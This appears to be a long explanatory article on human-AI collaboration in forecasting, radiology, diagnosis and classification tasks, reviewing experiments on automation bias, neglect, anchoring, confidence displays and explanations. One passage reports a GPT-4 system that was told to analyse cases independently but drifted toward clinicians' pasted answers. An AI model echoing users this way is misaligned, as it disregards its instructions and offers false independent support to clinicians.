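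Byun and Wilder asked when such a person can use the AI in a way that is guaranteed to improve on their own forecasts, whatever the AI's true accuracy within a plausible range. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's, or tend to go in the opposite direction, the person needs to assume only that the AI's forecasts have some minimum connection with the truth. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, a guarantee is possible only when

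γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, and δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth. An accurate person's forecasts have little noise, so even a small tendency to share errors with the AI rules out a guarantee. The condition compares the combination with the person alone, so meeting it guarantees augmentation but not complementarity.

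Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. Some correlation is unavoidable when events are uncertain, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction.

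The researchers also tried prompts meant to make the AI's errors less like people's. Telling it to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and to −0.34 on the survey experiments, the only negative correlation any prompt produced. Combining the two sets of forecasts then reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

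The theory allows for every outcome from impairment to complementarity. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to find out which outcomes are common. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and each measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed.

The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

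| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but they did not beat the better of the two working alone. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but it did much worse than the AI when the AI was better.

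The results also depended on the type of task. On decisions, which Vaccaro and colleagues define as choices from a fixed set of options, a person and an AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (−0.27). On creating content such as text or images, they did better on average (+0.19). That gain was not clearly different from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

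### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative ability with two tasks from an experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera and colleagues, 2023). In one task, online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. People alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In the other, workers identified birds in photographs. People alone were 81% accurate, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%.

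Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The experiment's details partly support this. The AI was a mock-up, set to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only 3 of 10 items from two difficult groups. The researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate and warned some of them about its low accuracy whenever an item from a difficult group came up.

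For birds, people and the AI together did better than either alone only when participants received these warnings. One difficult group was two similar woodpeckers, which people could tell apart reasonably well on their own. They did significantly worse when they saw the AI's answer without a warning, but with the warning they used their own ability again.

For hotel reviews, the AI did badly on very short reviews and on those with many exclamation marks. Warning participants about these types of review did not make them significantly more accurate on them. A likely reason is that people who are right only 55% of the time have no better answer than the AI's.

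However, people who were better than the AI at a task did not always gain measurably from its help. In a third task, labelling satellite images, people alone were about 90% accurate, and the AI made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. Each version of each task had only about 25 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a small gain.

### Why people often fall short of a better AI

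Campagner and colleagues provide more direct evidence from seven medical studies. In each study, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Researchers can therefore count how often clinicians were right when they kept a diagnosis that differed from the AI's.

| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Correct when they overrode the AI |
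|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

In three of the seven studies, clinicians using the AI did better than either clinicians or the AI alone. In those three, most of the clinicians' overrides were correct, and clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than clinicians alone, and most overrides were wrong.

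Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts from the four unsuccessful studies suggest instead that clinicians lost far more by ignoring the AI than by deferring to it. The clinicians kept a wrong diagnosis 1,339 times when the AI was right, and gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong AI answer 169 times.

This may also explain much of the pattern in the meta-analysis. In all seven studies, the AI was usually right when clinicians switched to its answer, so their accuracy improved. But in six of the seven, they kept their own diagnosis in most disagreements. People who behave like this will become somewhat more accurate than they were alone, which is enough to beat an AI that is no better than they are, but often not enough to beat one that is much better.

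The studies are not a controlled test of this explanation. Five of the seven used a simulated AI, and some differences are small, such as the gain of about 1.5 points for ulcerative colitis.

### What the averages leave out

The results of the meta-analysis varied greatly. When people and AI working together were compared with the better of the two alone, Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in results reflected something other than sampling error. A hospital or a bank therefore can't predict much about its own staff and software from the average of −0.23.

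The experiments also cover a narrow range of arrangements. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. None covered tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, because the researchers needed a score for each working alone.

A reviewer raised another objection, which appears in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. Organizations often keep people involved in high-stakes decisions to prevent rare but very serious errors, which barely affect average performance. The published paper accepts this point and proposes measures that account for how likely and how serious different errors are. It does not show that people catch the rare, serious ones, so an organization that keeps people involved for this reason would need to check whether they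 do.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. That could have meant the losses were fading as AI and the designs around it improved.

### Later evidence on language models

More recent results do not support that hope. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the analysis updates itself as new studies appear. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis.

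The averages were similar to those from 2024. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Removing outlying experiments reduced this loss to −0.20.

The estimate of the loss is less certain than the size of the analysis suggests. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone, and the experiments that measured it may differ from the rest. The AI agents may also have made errors. A second AI system found no errors in the numbers taken from 30 papers, but the human checks were small and the researchers did them themselves. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind current ones.

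Reviews of medical studies have reached similar conclusions. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though they describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that medical AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

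Results were more encouraging when people could converse with the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered first alone and then with one of two language models from 2024, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, the researchers estimated that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.

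People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. The best possible total in the 100-case example doesn't include such gains, because it leaves out every case that both the person and the AI got wrong. In a conversation, a person can question a step in the AI's reasoning or supply a missing idea, and the two can reach an answer that neither had at the start.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. These people did better than people working alone only on questions the AI got right, and they did worse on every question it got wrong. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain available from always choosing the correct side.

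The two experiments used different people, questions and AI systems, so conversation may not be the only cause of the difference. Some of the gain may come from asking the AI again in different words, which software could do without a person. People would also have fewer errors to correct with stronger models.

The conversations also showed that skill at working alone and skill at working with AI are partly separate. The estimated correlation between them was at most 0.64, so the people who did best alone were not always the ones who did best with AI. People who were better at working out what information the AI had and what else they needed to give it got better responses, although they were no better at solving the problems alone. A bank that picks its most accurate officers to work with a model may not be picking those who will use it best.

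## How experts combine a prediction with their own judgement

An expert who sees an AI's prediction must decide how much to change their own estimate. Probability theory defines the best answer, but doctors in experiments have erred in both directions. Radiologists gave a good AI too little weight, while other physicians kept following a classification that their own results contradicted.

### Updating in odds

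The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 70% means odds of 70 to 30, or about 2.33. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears when a hypothesis is true, divided by how often it appears when the hypothesis is false. If an AI flags 60% of patients who have pneumonia and 20% of those who don't, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a patient's odds of pneumonia were 1 to 4 before the flag (a probability of 20%), they are 3 to 4 after it (43%).

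Suppose that half of all patients with certain symptoms have pneumonia, so the odds start out even. A radiologist and an AI each read the same patient's X-ray and put the probability of pneumonia at 70%. Moving from even odds to 70% takes a likelihood ratio of 2.33. If the two opinions were independent evidence, the combined odds would be 2.33 × 2.33, or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of about 84%.

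But both opinions come from the same image. If the AI has detected only signs that the radiologist has already seen, its prediction adds no information, so its likelihood ratio for this radiologist is 1 and the right answer is still 70%. If the AI has also detected some new signs, the right answer is usually between 70% and 84%.

### A formula with two possible errors

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, adapted Bayes' rule to allow for mistakes. They used logarithms, so that the multiplication becomes an addition:

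log [*p*(1 | *A*, *H*) / *p*(0 | *A*, *H*)] = *b* × log [π(*A* | 1, *s*) / π(*A* | 0, *s*)] + *d* × log [π(1 | *H*) / π(0 | *H*)]

- 1 means that the patient has the condition, and 0 means that they don't.
- *A* is the AI's prediction, and *H* is everything the radiologist knows without it.
- *p* is the probability in the radiologist's mind, and π is the true probability. The vertical bar means "given".
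- The left-hand side is the radiologist's final belief, as log odds.
- The term after *b* is the log of the AI's likelihood ratio, and the term after *d* is the log odds based on the radiologist's own information.
- *s* is what the radiologist allows for when judging how much the prediction adds. It equals *H* if they allow for what they have already seen, and it is empty if they treat the prediction as independent.
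- *b* and *d* are the weights the radiologist gives to the AI's evidence and to their own.

With *b* = *d* = 1 and *s* = *H*, the formula is Bayes' rule and the radiologist makes perfect use of the prediction.

Experts can make two errors. The first is to get the weights wrong, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect if *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias if *b* is larger. The second is to leave *s* empty, which they call signal dependence neglect. A radiologist who makes this second error double counts the signs that the AI also relies on.

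A radiologist whose only error is giving the AI's prediction too little weight still benefits from it, because their belief moves in the right direction, but not far enough. If the prediction changes their decision, the new decision is the one that the full evidence supports. A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's information and their own can shift their belief too far, or even in the wrong direction.

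A rarer condition makes it easiest to see how a radiologist can adjust an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have the condition. The radiologist sees a faint shadow on the X-ray and estimates 40%, while the AI gives 30% from the same image. Compared with the 10% base rate, the AI's prediction is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will go from 40% to 72%. But the AI's 30% already takes the shadow into account, so it should probably lower the radiologist's estimate, if it changes it at all.

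### The experiment with 227 radiologists

To find out which errors experts make, Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible finding, the radiologists set a probability on a slider and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

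Most of the radiologists, 159, read a different set of 15 patients in each of the four conditions. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier predictions. The other 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers used the last two groups to fit the formula, because in those groups they could see how a radiologist's view of the same patient changed.

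The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists. The specialists read every case with the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%.

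The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, as measured by the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AI scored 0.85, and the best statistical combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's prediction scored 0.88.

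Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the AI's by 18%. But it did not bring the radiologists significantly closer to the panel's answers, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average distance from the panel's answers by 4%, possibly in part because the panel had read the same history.

The AI produced no average gain because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Its predictions helped when they gave a finding a very low probability and did harm when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also improved the judgements of radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that a finding was absent. Someone who used the predictions perfectly would not have done worse on average in any of these groups.

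### Too little weight and double counting at once

Agarwal and colleagues fitted three versions of the formula to the data. The best-fitting version had *b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88 and an empty *s*. In other words, the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, but gave it only about a quarter of the weight appropriate for independent evidence. The versions in which radiologists allowed for overlap between the two fitted significantly worse.

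These two errors partly offset each other. When the radiologist and the AI both reach 70%, the estimated weights give a final probability of 72%, which is about right if the AI adds nothing new but far too low if its evidence is independent. In the faint shadow example, the weights raise the radiologist's estimate from 40% to 50%, which is still the wrong direction. In the experiment, too, radiologists on average raised their probabilities after seeing an AI prediction between 20% and 60%, whereas perfect use of the evidence would have lowered them.

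The researchers also sorted the cases by how the prediction would look to someone who ignored the overlap. Error here is the distance from the panel's answer on a scale from 0 to 1, so a negative change is an improvement.

| How the prediction looks if one ignores the overlap | Share of cases | Change in radiologists' error | Change with perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stronger than it really is | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
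| Stronger than it really is | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Evidence for the opposite conclusion | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Low weight alone would have produced smaller gains in every row, but not the losses in the second and third.

Encouraging radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore not be enough, and it could backfire. If they gave the AI's evidence full weight but still ignored the overlap, their estimates in the two examples would rise to 84% and 72%. They would need to know when the AI had found something they had missed.

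Amin and colleagues' theory of information overlap assumes that people give the AI's evidence its full weight, but the radiologists gave it far less. Double counting would then do less harm than the theory predicts, and new information from the AI would bring smaller gains.

These weights describe the radiologists as a group, and individuals varied a great deal. With the AI, 48% of them improved on the two main findings. The results held up under several other ways of building the panel's answers, but the radiologists used an old image model, and only for a short time. People may well give more weight to a newer system, or learn with practice when it is useful.

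The lack of an average gain also depends somewhat on the measure. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the same radiologists on 15 findings instead of two and counted yes-or-no answers. Their accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Part of this small gain may come from the 35 radiologists who had the AI only when reading a case for the second time.

### Does the formula describe how people think?

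The formula fits the radiologists' averages, but people may not reason in odds. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) tested the formula on 377 US residents in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (the DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice, here an AI). Participants looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then told them that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and they could revise their estimate. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of estimates.

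The AI was right 76% of the time and the participants' first estimates were right 61% of the time, yet participants left their estimates unchanged in 79% of cases. By the odds formula, they again gave too little weight to the AI's evidence (0.51), and less than they gave to their own (0.78).

However, the formula did not match the pattern of changes. When the update is made in odds, someone who is nearly certain should hardly change their estimate. The AI said "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. If the AI said "over 21", someone who had put the probability of that at 1% should have raised it to just under 3%. Participants instead changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a view they had been almost sure of.

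A simpler rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in people's average responses, compared with 42% for the odds formula. Under this rule, people keep their estimate if the AI agrees with them and move a fixed fraction of the way towards 50% if it disagrees. The best-fitting fraction was 56%, which moves a person at 1% to about 28% and a person at 20% to about 37%. A more flexible version of the rule described about two-thirds of the participants better than the odds formula did, and the formula described the rest better.

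People who follow this rule don't change their judgement when the AI agrees with them, so they don't double count. The radiologists may have behaved differently because they saw a probability instead of a simple verdict. Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the radiologists' data and found hints of the same pattern where the AI was fairly certain, so the weight of 0.26 is better interpreted as an average across cases than as a fixed weight applied in each one.

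Half of the participants also learned how accurate the AI was and how often it made each kind of error. This information would let them apply Bayes' rule if the AI's evidence were independent of theirs, but they revised their estimates in much the same way as the other participants.

### Physicians who followed a wrong classification

Doctors can also give an AI prediction too much weight. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which 223 physicians received a worthless AI classification and could see the evidence against it. They treated patients with a fictitious disease. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, and an AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

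In reality, the drug worked equally well for both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer.

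| Experiment | AI's classification | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug is useless | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug is useless | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians treated patients according to the label and came to believe it was right. So when the drug worked, they withheld a useful treatment from many patients in the "low sensitivity" group.

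Following the label also limited what the physicians could learn. In the first experiment, they left on average only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they could hardly tell how those patients would have done without the drug. They left about 13 patients in the other group untreated, and their average rating for that group was almost exactly right.

Lack of evidence explains the second experiment less easily. The average physician left 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw most of them recover, but still rated the drug at 47. People often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered without it, so much of that error has nothing to do with AI. The effect of the classification is the gap of about 20 points between the two groups.

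Vinas and colleagues did not include a group who saw the same labels from a human source, so the experiments can't show that physicians defer to AI in particular. In an earlier study, the same researchers found a similar effect among members of the public without describing the classification as AI-based. The participants in the physician experiments identified themselves as physicians on an online survey platform. They also had no medical knowledge they could use to check the label, so following it was reasonable at first, but less so after they had seen dozens of outcomes.

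That lack of knowledge is probably the main difference from the radiology experiment. The radiologists could read the image themselves after years of training, and they gave the AI little weight. The physicians had only the label when the first patient arrived, so they relied on it. By the time they had results of their own, they already held a belief that those results had to overturn.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

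Psychologists have found the same opposing tendencies outside medicine. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model or a person to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform the person. People also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake.

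In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked participants to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, and then gave them advice. Participants moved their estimates further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from people.

These findings are compatible, because participants in the 2015 study had seen the model make mistakes, while those in the 2019 study mostly had not. Logg and colleagues also found that people's preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was their own judgement instead of another person's. People who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than members of the public did, and were less accurate as a result.

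People who give too little weight to an AI's advice do not necessarily dislike AI. Kovach and colleagues point out that people also give too little weight to advice from other people. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which participants received identical advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and found that participants revised their estimates similarly under both labels.

The type of task also affects whether people prefer AI or human judgement. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. MIT's *How we really judge AI* reports that people preferred AI only when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for a personal approach. Forecasting sales meets both conditions more easily than treating a patient. But these preferences don't show how much someone will change their own estimate after seeing another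 one.

### What pushes people towards one error or the other

People who are confident in their own judgement tend to give the AI too little weight. In the experiment with faces, when the AI contradicted participants, those who were more confident in their first estimates moved less towards the AI's estimate, and those who thought the AI was more accurate moved more.

Martin compared how confident the radiologists were with how often they agreed with the panel. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI. Radiologists whose match was one standard deviation closer gained about half a percentage point more, a difference as large as the average gain. Less accurate radiologists also gained more, because they had more errors to correct. These are associations, and the one with how closely confidence matched accuracy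 was not statistically clear in several of Martin's alternative analyses.

Persuasive advice can instead make people trust an AI too much. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that medical students treated an AI that explained its recommendations as 15 percentage points more accurate than it was. Experience offers some protection. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced doctors did. Experienced doctors can check an explanation against what they already know, while students may take the explanation itself as evidence. But expertise may also lead people to discount good advice, as it did with the professional forecasters.

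People also need to see the AI's mistakes to correct over-reliance on it. A wrong forecast is easy to spot, and the people in the 2015 study reacted strongly when they saw one. In the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians could not tell from any single patient that the classification was wrong, because a "highly sensitive" patient who fails to recover may just be unlucky. They had to compare recovery rates across both groups, with and without the drug, and keep count in their heads. Many predictions at work are also hard to judge from a single case. A loan officer who sees one applicant with a good score default learns very little about whether the score is useful.

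Asking experts whether they trust an AI is a poor way to find out which error they are making. Only 16% of the radiologists surveyed after the experiment thought the AI was inaccurate, yet as a group they gave its evidence very little weight. In the first drug experiment, neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability clearly predicted how closely they followed its classification.

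## How the order, explanation and format of a prediction affect its use

An organization can change what its experts see, and when, more easily than it can change how they weigh evidence. Whoever designs the tool decides whether the expert or the AI judges first, whether the screen shows how certain the AI is, whether it shows the AI's reasons and in what form, and whether the expert can question the AI. Each choice should help experts follow the AI when it is right and override it when it is wrong, but several designs have made people follow it more whether it was right or wrong.

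### Who judges first

An expert who sees the AI's answer first may stop looking once that answer seems plausible. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency for later judgements to stay close to a first figure or idea. An expert who judges first has an independent view to compare with the AI's, but may be reluctant to change their own.

A trial in which access to GPT-4 made little difference to physicians' diagnostic scores led researchers to test both orders. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 in ordinary ChatGPT as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. Graders scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The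 median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

Goh and colleagues suggested that better prompting might have helped the physicians. The physicians may also have stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of these explanations, as the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* notes. The same model, GPT-4, was more useful for managing patients' care. In a trial of 92 physicians described in another 2026 review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, it raised scores on this task by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

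Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused Goh and colleagues' cases and scoring to test a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate with clinicians. It analysed the case, described where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed, commented on each diagnosis and invited discussion. Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources, and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's analysis.

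| Who judged | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians first, then the AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

In the study by Everett and colleagues, the AI improved the clinicians' performance in both orders (augmentation), but neither group did better than the AI alone. The paper gives the AI's own score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The 87% is the average, and the 90% apparently comes from the median, which was 89.5%. The clinicians' scores are averages, so 87% is the fairer comparison.

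The 75% is the average of the first answers from the 43 clinicians who judged before seeing the AI's prediction, not the score of a separate control group. Their rise to 82% therefore includes any gain from just looking at the case again. The 85% comes from other clinicians, who may have differed from these 43 in ability.

The gap of 3 points between the two orders could easily be chance, as the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of 10. The group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient. Anchoring could explain this. Being pulled towards an AI's answer usually helps when the AI is better than the clinicians, but would do harm when it is worse.

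Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the improvement over the earlier trial, but their clinicians also had more experience with generative AI. By the researchers' count, 8% were new to it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The clinicians had also watched a demonstration of how to paste the whole case into the system. Any of these differences may have contributed to the improvement.

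Asking experts for their judgement before showing them the AI's answer has a practical advantage even if it doesn't raise scores, because it leaves a record of what they thought on their own. Everett and colleagues used such records to count 52 cases in which the AI's input improved the clinician's final diagnosis and next steps, and 12 in which it made them worse. A hospital that shows the AI's answer first can't make this comparison without the clinician's initial judgement.

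### When the AI sees the expert's answer

A language model's answer can also move towards the clinician's. In the group that judged first, clinicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The system's instructions were to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it often did not.

Everett and colleagues compared 29 analyses the AI wrote without a clinician's answers and 29 it wrote after receiving them, matched by case. All three of the clinician's first diagnoses appeared in 3% of the analyses written without the answers and 48% of those written with them. For recommended next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%. The sample covered only two of the six patient cases, but the difference in diagnoses is large.

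An AI that repeats the clinician's ideas adds less information. It can also mislead the clinician, who may take its agreement as independent support.

Software could prevent this by sending the AI only the case and saving its analysis before adding the clinician's answer. The clinician could still judge the case first. Everett and colleagues did not test this approach, but withholding the answer is more reliable than telling a model to ignore it.

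### Making people think before they see the answer

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think about a case before they can rely on the AI, such as recording their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that it reduced over-reliance more than only showing people an explanation. It most helped people who enjoy demanding thinking, so it may be less useful for people most inclined to accept an answer without checking.

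Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes an experiment that npj Digital Medicine published in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions*. An AI helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

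If the AI was wrong every time in the last stage, as a reliability of 0% implies, then physicians who answered correctly in that stage had to override it. They therefore rejected the AI's answer more than half the time, even though most did not report that the AI had deteriorated. They seem to have doubted individual answers without concluding that the system was failing.

In the last stage, physicians who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer were 52% accurate, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Anchoring would produce the opposite result, but there were so few physicians that the difference could be chance, and Neely gives no margin of error. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that stage, which may have made the cases harder. Still, there is no sign in the experiment that judging first protects people from a failing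 AI.

One possible reason is that physicians who were unsure about a heart sound had no better answer of their own. Judging each case before seeing the AI's prediction also doesn't give reviewers a count of its errors across cases. According to Neely, the researchers suggest that organizations, rather than individual reviewers, monitor patterns across thousands of decisions. Neely also suggests mixing known errors into the cases and measuring how often reviewers catch them.

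### Showing how confident the AI is

A confidence score should help the expert see which cases need the most thought. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts*, tested this with online workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI's confidence scores for the reviews were poorly calibrated, so the researchers corrected them before the experiment.

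The AI got 8 of the 50 reviews in each set wrong, and 7 of those 8 were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Its error rate was 28% on those 25 and 4% on the rest, so a worker could find most of its errors by giving the low-confidence reviews more attention. When the screen showed the AI's answer and its confidence, people judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. People with the AI also did better than people or the AI alone on the book reviews and the law school questions.

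However, every group that saw the AI's answers also saw its confidence scores, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the scores. Other evidence suggests that showing a probability isn't enough for people to use it well. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw a probability for every finding and still misjudged how much it added to what they already knew.

A confidence score also can't reveal the errors an AI makes confidently. Bansal and colleagues' review sets had only one such error each, but an organization may face many more if its cases come to differ from those it used to calibrate the score. (Some tools reduce the score to three levels, which can also determine who handles the case.)

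### Why a reason has to help the expert check

Designers often add explanations to help experts notice when the AI's reasoning makes no sense. But an explanation can also make an answer more persuasive without making it easier to check.

The earlier example of 100 loan applications shows why this matters. The officer and the model, whose errors were independent, were both right in 68 cases. Only the model was right in 17, and only the officer in 12. Suppose that the officer follows the model in a share *f* of these 29 disagreements, whether the model is right or wrong. The number of correct decisions is then

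68 + 17*f* + 12(1 − *f*) = 80 + 5*f*

A more persuasive explanation raises *f*, but the total can't go above the 85 that the model achieves alone. If the explanation lets the officer check the answer, they might follow the model in 80% of the disagreements where it is right and only 20% of those where it is wrong. The total would then rise to about 91.

Earlier studies had found that explanations made people more accurate, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that in every study they compared, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it helped. In one, people alone detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, people who saw the AI's answers and explanations with 75%, and the AI alone with 87%. Explanations could produce results like these just by persuading people to accept the AI's answers more often.

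When Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to people's, explanations no longer helped. No type made people significantly more accurate than the confidence score alone. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the law school questions, they were short arguments for the answers, which the researchers condensed or wrote themselves. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

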